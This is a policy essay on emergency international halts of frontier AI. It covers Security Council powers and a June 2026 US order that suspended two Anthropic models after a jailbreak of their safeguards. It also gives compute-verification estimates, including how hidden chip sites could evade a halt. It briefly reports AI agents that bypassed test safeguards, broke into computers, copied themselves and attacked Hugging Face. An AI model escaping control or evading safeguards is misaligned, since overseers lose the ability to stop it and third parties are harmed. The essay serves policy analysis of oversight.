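Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, every member state must carry out the Security Council's decisions. Once the Council determines that there is a threat to the peace, it can demand provisional measures, impose sanctions or authorise force. It has interpreted "threat to the peace" broadly, applying the term to the Ebola outbreak in West Africa in 2014, so a runaway AI system could probably qualify.

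In July 2006, the Council's Resolution 1696 demanded that Iran suspend uranium enrichment and reprocessing, including research and development, with the IAEA verifying the suspension. This is probably the closest precedent for a binding international halt to dangerous R&D. The resolution came almost four years after the public learned of Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran did not suspend the work, and the Council imposed sanctions that December.

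The Council can act much faster when its leading members agree. On the day Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Council demanded that Iraq withdraw. Disagreement among those members can delay even an uncontroversial measure. In March 2020 the UN secretary-general called for a worldwide ceasefire during the pandemic, and the Council took 100 days to endorse it, partly because the United States and China argued over whether to mention the WHO.

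A substantive decision by the UN Security Council needs nine of the 15 votes and no vote against from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. Most notable AI models come from the United States and China. The Council could order a halt in Canada or South Korea without that country's consent, but the United States and China could each veto a halt on their own territory. Russia, which has little frontier AI of its own, could block a halt that both the United States and China wanted. No country has a veto in the General Assembly, but the Assembly can only recommend a halt.

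Calling a meeting is easier because it is a procedural matter, which needs nine votes and which no permanent member can veto. The Council first met on AI in July 2023. At that meeting, China's then ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that humanity should have "the ability to press the pause button at critical moments". CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, quotes the speech in its own case for regulation. The speech makes it harder for Chinese diplomats to argue that a halt is illegitimate in principle, though it did not commit China to anything.

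States have found one way around the veto by reversing the default. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lifted UN sanctions, but under Resolution 2231 they would return 30 days after any of the deal's main parties complained of a serious breach, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025 and the sanctions came back in September, although Russia and China rejected this as invalid.

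An AI agreement could work in the same way, with a halt that starts on a complaint and continues unless the Council votes to end it. It would need a period of hours instead of 30 days. The halt would also need an expiry date, or one permanent member could keep a rival's laboratory closed indefinitely by vetoing every attempt to reopen it. Getting the permanent members to sign would be harder, because the United States and China would be giving up the power to protect their own companies, whereas in 2015 the permanent members gave up some of their power to protect another country's nuclear programme.

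### Exchanging plans before the crisis

Some of the delay in an emergency comes from not knowing what everyone else will do. Mengesha, of the University of Amsterdam, calls this a coordination gap. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have internal triggers, and their policies commit them to withholding a model that lacks the required safeguards. But each policy covers only that company's decisions. A regulator or a cloud provider that saw the same warning would have its own plan or none, and the parties would not discuss how to respond together until the crisis had begun.

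Mengesha's remedy, proposed in a March 2026 paper, is that everyone who would have to respond should exchange "if-then" plans beforehand. Each plan states which signals would make an organisation act, what it would do and what resources it has set aside. It also explains why those signals call for that action, so that others can predict how the organisation would respond to a case the plan does not mention.

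Comparing plans could expose conflicts that nobody would notice by reading only one of them. Suppose a developer plans to switch off a compromised model within an hour, but an ambulance service that uses it needs six hours to go back to manual dispatching. The service would be unable to dispatch ambulances for five hours. The two organisations could fix this with a phone call if they knew about it early enough.

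Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry to organise the exchange. An independent panel would choose the scenarios, and a public authority would collect standardised, dated plans from developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies. The authority would look for gaps and incompatible plans, and would update the scenarios after drills and real incidents. The scenarios could be public while the plans stayed restricted. A company with good plans might receive lighter regulation or access to public computing power. A company might also post a bond, which it would forfeit if its own trigger for action was met and it did nothing.

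The paper supports its argument with experiments on climate cooperation, in which players must jointly invest enough to avoid a catastrophe. Cooperation collapses when the players do not know where the catastrophic threshold lies. This is better evidence for agreeing on triggers than for exchanging plans, because players who exchange plans learn what the others intend but not where the danger begins.

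Mengesha expects companies to resist setting specific triggers, because a published trigger limits what their managers can do later and weakens their position in negotiations with regulators. Badly set triggers can cause false alarms, which damage trust and create pressure to relax the rules, or miss real dangers and let harm build up. Some companies' plans may also undermine each other. Anthropic, for example, has noted that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without such safeguards.

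The paper argues that transparency might improve coordination substantially even without legal commitments. This is plausible for organisations that want the same outcome and mainly risk obstructing each other, but less convincing for rivals, since a government that knows exactly when its competitor will stop can plan to take advantage. The registry also relies on a public authority that can reward and penalise companies, and no such authority exists above states. Governments could still exchange plans for a few scenarios they all fear, such as agents that copy themselves across borders. Because this would need no treaty or vote, it is one of the few steps they could take within months.

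### The leaders' call of September 2026

On 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, Norway and Finland launched an appeal to keep frontier AI under human control. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the full text and lists the original signatories. The signatories ask companies for safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. Finally, they ask UN member states to consider setting up a new international body that would write common rules, help check whether they are followed and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

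The Call asks states only to explore the idea and to build on existing mechanisms, which is weaker than the demand for a UN watchdog that some coverage described. It never mentions a halt. The institution would call a meeting, but the Call does not specify which capabilities count, who would measure them or what the meeting could decide.

Published counts of the signatories differ, mostly because the list kept growing. The original 22 signatories were European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and 21 leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including both the president and the prime minister of Finland. Most are heads of state or government, but foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. By 25 September there were 26, according to Perspektif,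 which points out that von der Leyen's signature does not mean every EU country supports the Call.

France joined on 23 September. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, Italy and Poland had not joined as of 25 September, and Japan and India had not signed as of 22 September. Without the United States and China, the signatories could discuss most frontier models but not stop their development.

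They could do more to detect when a threshold has been crossed. Five countries on the list (Australia, Canada, France, Kenya and Singapore) and the EU belong to the Network and have some experience of testing released models together, but they would depend on American and Chinese developers for access to unreleased ones.

A duty to convene would also make it diplomatically easier to request a meeting. At present, a government that wants an urgent meeting about an American model has to accuse the United States of allowing something dangerous. That would be unnecessary if a test result triggered the meeting automatically. But the Call's only trigger is a capability threshold, although its opening paragraphs refer to AI systems that got around test safeguards and broke into real computers. An institution that followed the text literally could have no procedure for an escaped agent.

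The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, welcomed the leaders' appeals at the UN that week, but Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, added that the urgency of the situation "requires practical solutions". That is a fair criticism of a one-page text, though a short text with no obligations is easier for 26 governments to sign within a week.

Stanciuc reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, stayed off the list while planning to broker his own global agreement during the UK's G20 presidency. On 12 November the British and Norwegian governments agreed to look for ways their initiatives could reinforce each other, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The statement creates no legal obligations and does not mention thresholds or emergency meetings.

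## Carrying out, verifying and ending a halt

A decision to halt has no effect until someone switches something off. Who does this and how quickly they can act depend mainly on where the model's weights are and who runs the computers. The times in the table's first two rows are rough estimates, and the third comes from an American case in June 2026.

| What stops | Who can stop it | How fast | What keeps running |
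|---|---|---|---|
| A training run | Developer, data-centre operator, or the government where the chips are | Minutes to hours after the order | Other training runs and all finished models |
| Use inside the company | Developer, or its government if it knows about the use and has the legal power | Minutes to hours | Public products |
| Public access | Developer and the cloud companies that offer the model | Hours | Use by the developer's own staff, and other models |
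| Copies outside the developer's control | Whoever runs each copy, or the police and cloud companies, one copy at a time | Days at best, perhaps never | Every copy that nobody has found |

Stopping a training run destroys very little work, because developers regularly save the model's state in case a machine fails. A company can continue almost where it left off when the halt ends. It could also use a saved copy to continue secretly on other computers during the halt, so governments that halt a run need to know where the saved copies are.

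Internal use is the hardest to see from outside. A company could close a model to the public but let its engineers keep using it to build the next one, possibly without anyone outside the company noticing.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, treat the spread of copies of a rogue model as a separate emergency. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt. They would start by finding the computers that the model runs on, for example by tracing its internet address. Cloud companies, online banks and freelance-work sites could also check identities more strictly to make it harder for the model to rent servers or earn money.

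Shutting down copies of an AI in a few data centres is fairly simple, but it may be impossible once they have spread to personal computers. Barnett and colleagues list ideas for further research that include switching off parts of the electricity grid and using electromagnetic pulse weapons, either of which could disable hospitals as well as the AI. A halt is much easier and less damaging while the weights are still in a few known places.

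### The American withdrawal of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, told officials that its researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

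According to an Anthropic source, officials telephoned at 1 pm Eastern time on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. An official told Axios that the administration had already spent hours trying to persuade the company. The Commerce Department's written order arrived at 5.21 pm. Anthropic posted a notice of the suspension at 8.50 pm, according to IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm, less than five hours after the order arrived.

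The order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It also asked Amazon's cloud service to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Anthropic's other models stayed available.

### The legal power behind the order

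Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export and takes effect immediately, without public consultation. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and does not publish them, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Bloomberg obtained this one and published it on 16 June.

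Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that could reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

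It is doubtful whether these grounds cover what Commerce did. The second concerns particular countries, but the order covered every foreign national, including citizens of American allies. Using a model over the internet also may not count as an export, because the user receives only answers while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law did not cover it.

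Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues against one reply the government could make, that a foreign company might distil the model by collecting its answers. The rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original source code from it. Access to a model should likewise not count as a controlled release just because distillation is possible.

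Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, is more sympathetic. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he argues that some answers might themselves be controlled technology, such as information needed to carry out a cyberattack. But the government would still have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to block those answers. Otherwise, it would have no reason to block all the others.

On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Commerce lifted it a week later. Another government that wanted to copy the method would need a clearer law, because a company less willing to comply could have kept its model running for those weeks while it fought the order in court.

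### Foreign users and the conditions for return

Foreign and American users lost access at the same time, but some American organisations got it back first. On 26 June Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, "certain trusted partners" and those partners' foreign staff from the order on Mythos 5. The partners were American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to Mythos 5 to its other partners, including foreign ones. A foreign company that defended its network with Mythos 5 could therefore have waited longer than an American competitor. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (2026) reports that the shutdown renewed calls in Europe for "sovereign AI", meaning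 models and computers under a country's own control.

The return depended on a technical fix and on promises about future conduct. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches requests and answers, to block the method in Amazon's report. By Anthropic's account, it works in more than 99% of cases, and the government's testers at CAISI agreed that Anthropic's safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

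Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, quickly report serious jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards), and provide staff and computing power for joint research. DW reported that, in a letter Reuters saw, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the company's agreement to proactively detect and address security risks.

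It is unclear how much danger the halt averted. Anthropic tested the reported method on other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. All the models it tested could also write the one demonstration attack in the report. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. But David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. The public evidence favours Anthropic's view, though most of it comes from the company itself. If Anthropic is right, the halt removed one model but left the same ability available in others.

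### From a national halt to an international one

The June case shows that a government can stop public access to a frontier model within hours, even when the company disagrees, and that it can reverse the decision in under three weeks. The halt worked because the company was American and complied, and because nobody outside the company and its cloud providers was known to hold the weights. The Australian government could not have done the same to OpenAI after the Medicare breach. It could have blocked OpenAI's services in Australia, but the agent was running on computers elsewhere.

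The case involved almost no verification. Anyone with an account could check that Fable 5 was gone. If the US government had ordered Anthropic to stop training instead, customers would not have noticed, and the Chinese government would have had no reason to trust the announcement. The order also left Anthropic's American staff free to use both models and to train new ones.

No competitor had to stop in the June case, either. In an international halt, each government would ask its own companies to give up an advantage while relying on a rival to do the same, and the June case doesn't show whether any government would accept that. It also provides little evidence about long halts, since 19 days is too short for secret training to matter much unless someone has a very large number of hidden chips.

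### How outsiders could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two parts. Inspectors must check that a country's declared computing is what the country says it is and follows the rules. They must also check that the country is not doing large-scale undeclared computing, whether at a known data centre or a hidden one.

A cheat can choose which part of a verification system to attack, so the system is about as good as its weakest part. Suppose inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden sites. A sensible cheat would build a hidden site and face about a 30% chance of being caught.

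The table lists the main methods. Most entries in the last column are based on Barnett and colleagues' 2025 grades. The entries for sensors and network taps are based on Baker and colleagues, who found that both still needed significant research.

| Method | What it can reveal | Main weakness | Technically ready in 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | What a developer claims to have trained and run | The developer can lie or leave things out | Yes |
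| Chip records | Who received how many chips, and where | Smuggled chips and incomplete records of old sales | Yes |
| Inspections | Whether the chips are where the records place them | Inspectors can visit only sites they know about | Yes |
| Power meters and other sensors | How hard the chips are working | Cannot alone identify the work | No |
| Network taps | Whether data passing between chips fits the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | No |
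| On-chip mechanisms | A signed record of what each chip ran | Attackers could probably defeat current versions | No |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and false declarations | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are | Yes |

"Yes" means only that no technical obstacle remains. No treaty gives anyone the right to inspect another country's AI data centres, and an inspectorate would take time to recruit and train. Countries can also use their intelligence agencies without anyone's permission, but may be unable to show the evidence to others.

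Suppose inspectors combine these methods at a data centre with 20,000 chips, each capable of 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. In 30 days the chips can perform about 2 × 10^25 operations. The operator declares 1.2 × 10^25 operations of permitted work, but power meter readings suggest that the chips were busy all month, which leaves about 8 × 10^24 operations unexplained. There may be an innocent reason, such as inefficient software. The inspectors could ask to rerun a sample of the declared work on separate computers that both sides trust. If the results or running times did not match, the declaration would probably be wrong.

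Companies would not want inspectors to see their weights or code during these checks. One partial solution is confidential computing, a security feature built into some AI chips. Both sides first approve a test program. The company then supplies its model and the inspectors supply their questions, both encrypted, and the chip runs the program without showing either side the other's material. It then releases a signed result, which could be as short as "pass" or "fail". The UK institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic and the organisation OpenMined. Baker and colleagues expect that determined attackers could hack current versions, so a state would be unwise to rely on one that a rival had built.

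Inspectors can verify fairly well that a whole data centre has been switched off, because its power use falls to almost nothing. But many data centres serve harmless customers as well as AI developers. A narrower halt would disrupt those customers less but be much harder to verify, because inspectors would have to know what work the chips were doing. With current methods, they would have to rely mostly on declarations and whistleblowers.

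### How long a halt could hold against secret training

Suppose a halt forbids any training run of 10^26 operations, and someone tries to carry one out in secret. The time it takes is

10^26 ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per chip per second).

If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40% of an Nvidia H100's theoretical maximum, 100,000 chips would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The power figures below are scaled from an estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that a site with computing power equal to 10,000 H100s draws 10 megawatts.

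| Hidden chips | Power | Time for 10^26 operations | Time for 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 289 days | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 7.9 years | 289 days |

The same formula gives the smallest site that inspectors must be able to find, which is about 96,000 chips for a 30-day halt, about 16,000 for six months and about 8,000 for a year. In practice they should look for sites half that size or smaller, because someone evading the halt could link two of them.

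Short halts are much easier to police than long ones. According to the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), sites with the computing power of more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide, and governments could locate large data centres within days or weeks. Intelligence agencies probably know of most such sites already. If so, governments could police a month-long halt on training fairly reliably without new technology.

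A year-long halt would require finding sites that draw about 8 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. Inspectors could visit that many, but the estimate covers only buildings that their owners openly describe as data centres. Someone could put 8,000 chips in a factory that already used a lot of electricity, although the cooling equipment might reveal them. Researchers have begun to study undersea sites, as in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), but it is still unclear whether anyone could build a large enough cluster there.

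Chip records would have to be extremely accurate to rule out such a site on their own. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million, so 10,000 missing chips would be about 0.05% of the total. Epoch AI has used public sources to identify the buildings that hold about 15% of the stock, and governments could find many more chips by ordering suppliers and owners to disclose their records. But the median estimate is that 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 alone. If one group collected them all, it could complete a secret run in about three weeks.

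These times could be shorter if a developer had saved a copy of a partly finished run before the halt. If the run was 90% complete, 10,000 chips could finish it in 29 days instead of 289. Faster chips and more efficient training methods would also shorten the times. Some frontier models already use fewer than 10^26 operations, so that number is not a natural boundary between safe and dangerous runs. If a dangerous run needed only 10^25 operations, inspectors would have to find sites one-tenth as large.

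These calculations also apply only to training. Running a stolen copy of a finished model takes so few chips that looking for large buildings would not reveal it.

Judging by these numbers, a halt on large training runs could hold for a few months with inspections of known sites and good intelligence. To make it last for years, governments would also have to control the supply of new chips. Inspectors could then concentrate at the start on finding chips that were already hidden, because no new ones could reach a secret site.

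Barnett and colleagues suggest going further by stopping the production of advanced AI chips altogether. Rivals could check this fairly easily, since the factories are few and large, and satellite images and electricity use would show whether they were running. But a production stop would not affect the millions of chips that already exist, and it would penalise all buyers even though only a few need to be stopped.

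### Hospitals, firms and other users

A halt can itself cause harm. Suppose a hospital uses the halted model to sort urgent referrals from routine ones. If the model becomes unavailable at 10 pm on a Friday, the night staff have to sort them by hand, and an urgent patient may wait longer. A company may not know it depends on the model, because a supplier's software may call it in the background or switch automatically to the newest version. After the June order, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to trace these hidden connections and, before switching to another model, to check whether it would meet their legal and contractual requirements.

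The June withdrawal probably caused less disruption than an international halt would. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few organisations can have built anything essential around it. Its users could also switch to Claude Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model. A halt on every model above a certain ability would leave users with only older models, and a halt that shut down whole data centres might make those unavailable too.

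Planning can reduce the harm. The World Internet Conference recommends that high-risk systems have options for human takeover, reduced functions, rollback to an earlier version and shutdown ready before deployment. The hospital could keep an older model configured for referrals and test it every few months. A halt order could give emergency services a short time to switch over, unless the model was actively attacking something. The draft treaty would let data centres continue permitted work under monitoring, which protects users but brings back the problem of checking what the chips are doing.

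### False alarms and abuse

Any system that monitors many sites will produce false alarms. If inspectors monitored 1,000 data centres and each had a 1% chance per month of a misleading reading, about ten a month would need investigation. Shutting down every flagged site would soon discredit the system. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for an explanation, followed by a focused investigation and then more intrusive checks. A temporary pause of the suspect computers would come only after these steps, because it costs more and is more likely to escalate a dispute. In an emergency, investigators might have to skip some steps.

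Deliberate abuse is harder to deal with. The June order came during a long dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration, which had designated the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. An official told Axios that other models did not reach the level of Mythos, which would explain why only Anthropic received a letter. The government never published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether it singled out Anthropic because of the dispute or because of its models' capabilities. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had received only verbal evidence when it complied.

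Several safeguards would make both mistakes and abuse less likely:

- **Narrow scope.** The order could have required Anthropic to block the reported method, or to suspend cybersecurity requests, and left other uses alone. The new classifier eventually did something close to the first. A narrow order is of little use, though, when nobody yet knows what has gone wrong.
- **Automatic expiry.** A halt could end after seven days unless officials presented new evidence. The June order instead ended when Commerce chose to lift it. Expiry can also encourage a developer to wait instead of fixing the problem, so officials should be able to renew a halt if the fix is late.
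- **Independent review.** Judges or technical experts outside the ministry could examine the secret evidence within 48 hours. The customer's lawsuit came 11 days after the order, which is slow for a measure that lasted 18.
- **Shared control.** If chips had built-in switches that could disable them remotely, whoever held the key could use it against a rival. Baker and colleagues suggest that mechanisms of this kind require approval from several parties. This protects against abuse but makes a justified halt slower, and it could give the developer's own government a veto.

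Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent, fair legal process based on technical facts. It also argued in June that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt all new frontier releases, because nobody can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. The company had an obvious interest in making this argument, but it is sound, because officials could choose which developers to punish if every model met the trigger for a halt.

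### Starting again

Restart conditions raise the same difficulty. A halt would never end if the developer had to prove that its model was safe. A better condition is one that an outsider can check, and the right one depends on why the halt began.

A jailbreak is the easiest case. Testers can try the reported method again, along with variations, and see how often it still works. Governments would also need to agree on how serious a jailbreak has to be. Anthropic and several other companies are drafting a scale with four criteria:

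- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to use
- how easily others could find it

Amazon's report would score low on the first criterion if weaker models could do the same things. A shared scale might have prevented the June dispute, or at least made clear what it was about. But the companies that sell the models are writing this scale, so governments should test it on past cases before adopting it.

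After an agent escapes, the developer should have to show how it got out, close that route and account for every copy it made of itself. Independent investigators would need the full logs. The developer could then restart the model without internet access and reconnect it in stages. Nobody can prove that no hidden copy exists, so the condition for restarting would have to be a search of an agreed scope.

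If a model is halted because it can design a weapon, there may be no fault to repair, and the model will still have that ability after the halt. The developer could restart it with stronger safeguards, for a small group of trusted users, or after defenders have had time to prepare. A training run could restart on condition that the developer pauses it at agreed points for tests. If none of these measures is enough, governments would have to replace the emergency halt with a lasting ban, which needs a different kind of agreement.

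The June case is a useful model for restoring access gradually. Selected organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, and the public regained access to Fable 5 five days later. In an international halt, however, restoring access first only to organisations from the developer's own country would give that country an advantage. The developer's government would also have an interest in declaring the problem solved. A testing institute from at least one affected country should therefore repeat the main test before a full restart, except where secrecy about CBRN makes this impossible.

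### Practising before an emergency

Governments can find many of the practical problems in advance by holding exercises. The World Health Organization's Polaris exercises are a good model. In the first, in April 2025, more than 15 countries spent two days responding to an imaginary virus spreading around the world. They used their real national emergency structures, shared information and practised sending health workers where they were needed. WHO held a second exercise, Polaris II, in April 2026.

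An AI version could begin with a fictional hospital reporting that an unknown agent had entered its computers. The hospital's government would have to find out which developer was responsible, reach someone there with the authority to act, and ask the governments where the agent was running to help stop it. Organisers would time each step. They could also hide a second copy of the agent with a cloud company that the participants had not contacted.

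The exercise should continue after the shutdown. Participants would have to confirm to a suspicious foreign government that the agent had stopped, keep the hospital working and agree on whether to restart. Some exercises should turn out to be false alarms, because officials who practise only for real emergencies may learn to halt quickly but not to admit that a halt was a mistake.

Most of this would be a tabletop exercise, but developers could test a few things on real systems. For example, they could move a small group of consenting customers to an older model for an hour and see what broke. This would reveal the hidden connections that firms had to look for in June, and the developers could still switch the newer model back on.

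WHO has a permanent staff to organise exercises, and most countries have a health emergency office to take part. AI has no equivalent of WHO, and the World Internet Conference lists cross-border information exchange and exercises among the clearest gaps in countries' preparations. The Network could write the technical scenarios, but the exercises should also include the people who answer the telephone at night, run the data centres and sign the legal orders, because they need the practice more than the Network's testing institutes do.

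## Why states hold back and what would bring them in

Exercises and inspections help only governments that have agreed to a halt, and so far none has. Two governments might both refuse to halt even if each would prefer that both did.

### A halt as a two-state game

Suppose two states, A and B, each have a leading AI developer, and each must decide whether to halt its developer without knowing what the other state will do. The payoffs below are invented. State A's payoff comes first in each pair, and higher is better.

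| | B halts | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A halts | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A continues | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both states do best if both halt, because the danger passes and neither falls behind. A state that halts alone does worst, because it falls behind and the danger remains.

Let q be the probability A assigns to B halting. Halting is worth 3q to A on average, and continuing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. A should therefore halt if 3q > 1 + q, or q is above one half. In this situation, which game theorists call a stag hunt, two governments that both want a halt can still continue because each expects the other to.

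Now suppose that continuing alone is worth 4 instead of 2, perhaps because a government expects a lasting military lead. Continuing is then worth 4q + (1 − q), or 1 + 3q, which is always more than the 3q from halting. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which A never halts, even if it is certain that B will.

Verification changes what each state believes about the other. If A thinks there is a 40% chance that B will halt, A continues in either game. If inspectors then report that B's data centres are idle, A might raise its estimate to 80%. In the stag hunt, halting is now worth 2.4 and continuing 1.8, so A halts. In the prisoner's dilemma, continuing is worth 3.4, so A still continues.

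In the prisoner's dilemma, states will halt only if the payoffs change. Suppose a state that continues alone has an 80% chance of being caught, and sanctions would then lower its payoff by 3. Its expected payoff from continuing alone is 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 1.6, and A halts if q is above about 42%. Shared benefits can also work. If states that halt together each gain an extra 2, for example from access to each other's safest models, the payoff from a joint halt rises to 5 and the threshold returns to one half.

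The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries outside the treaty. In 1990 its members agreed to set up a fund to help developing countries switch to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

Promises are much weaker because, in both games, A is better off if B halts, whatever A does. A therefore has a reason to promise a halt even if it plans to continue. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point in 1990.

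The model leaves out time, and including it can make a halt look easier to sustain. Suppose a halt is meant to last a year, but A can detect cheating after a month and resume. B has its advantage for only one month, so even at a payoff of 4, cheating averages (1 × 4 + 11 × 1) / 12 = 1.25, well below the 3 B would get by keeping to the halt. Fast verification can remove most of the gain from cheating, unless a month's lead is enough for a permanent win.

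The model also assumes that both governments believe the danger is real. A government that doesn't might value a joint halt at less than 1, and then no amount of inspection would persuade it to stop.

### What governments have said

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. At a June 2026 summit of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on technology supply chains, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg instead offered "innovation sovereignty" through partnerships among free-market economies, as IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports.

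Kratsios returned to the Council in September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into real computer systems. *Tech leaders to UN* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes him as saying that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) reports that President Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

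These statements suggest that the administration wants to stay ahead and sees little value in a joint halt. They do not mean that it opposes every halt, since it had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), argues that the United States has no incentive to accept international limits when it can regulate its companies at home.

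China's official position is more favourable to international rules. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the same September 2026 meeting that countries should improve oversight, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, with the UN as the main channel, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. He also objected to exclusive technology blocs that force countries to choose sides. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework.

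It is hard to know how much China's calls for oversight are worth, because China can make them without having to submit to any oversight while the United States refuses. Wilkinson and colleagues think China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. An offer by either country to let foreign inspectors into a data centre would be much better evidence of its support than another speech.

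The European Union has binding rules, and the president of its Commission signed the leaders' call of September 2026, but it also worries about growth. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses. Wilkinson and colleagues describe a wider shift from safety towards "competitiveness", driven partly by fear of American retaliation. They also note that France and Germany successfully lobbied to weaken the Act's requirements for foundation models, the large models on which developers build other products.

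The United Kingdom has moved towards international rules. In February 2025 it declined, like the United States, to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, partly because it thought the text lacked practical clarity on global governance. In September 2026 Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the Security Council that AI executives were right that preventing disaster could not be left to them. He wants a single set of global standards.

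States without frontier developers have no large training runs to halt. Many care more about getting AI than about restricting it, according to Wilkinson and colleagues. But some also fear the risks. Liberia's ambassador, for example, warned that hesitating now could lead to catastrophe.

The governments that most want international control are mostly those with the least to give up. They may still be right to want it, because they would share the harm from an accident without having received much of the profit.

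### Proposals to the Security Council

France convened the UN Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026, the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The speakers included Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Anthropic (Dario Amodei) and Hugging Face (Clément Delangue). OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier. The company's forensic timeline records about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*).

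Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises what each speaker proposed:

- Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents, a shared way to report them, and international agreements that promote AI which is safe by design. He also called for frontier AI to need a licence, according to Stanciuc.
- Altman proposed common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels through which governments, infrastructure operators and experts could share vulnerabilities.
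- Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to verify each other's commitments, common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a notification system for serious incidents.
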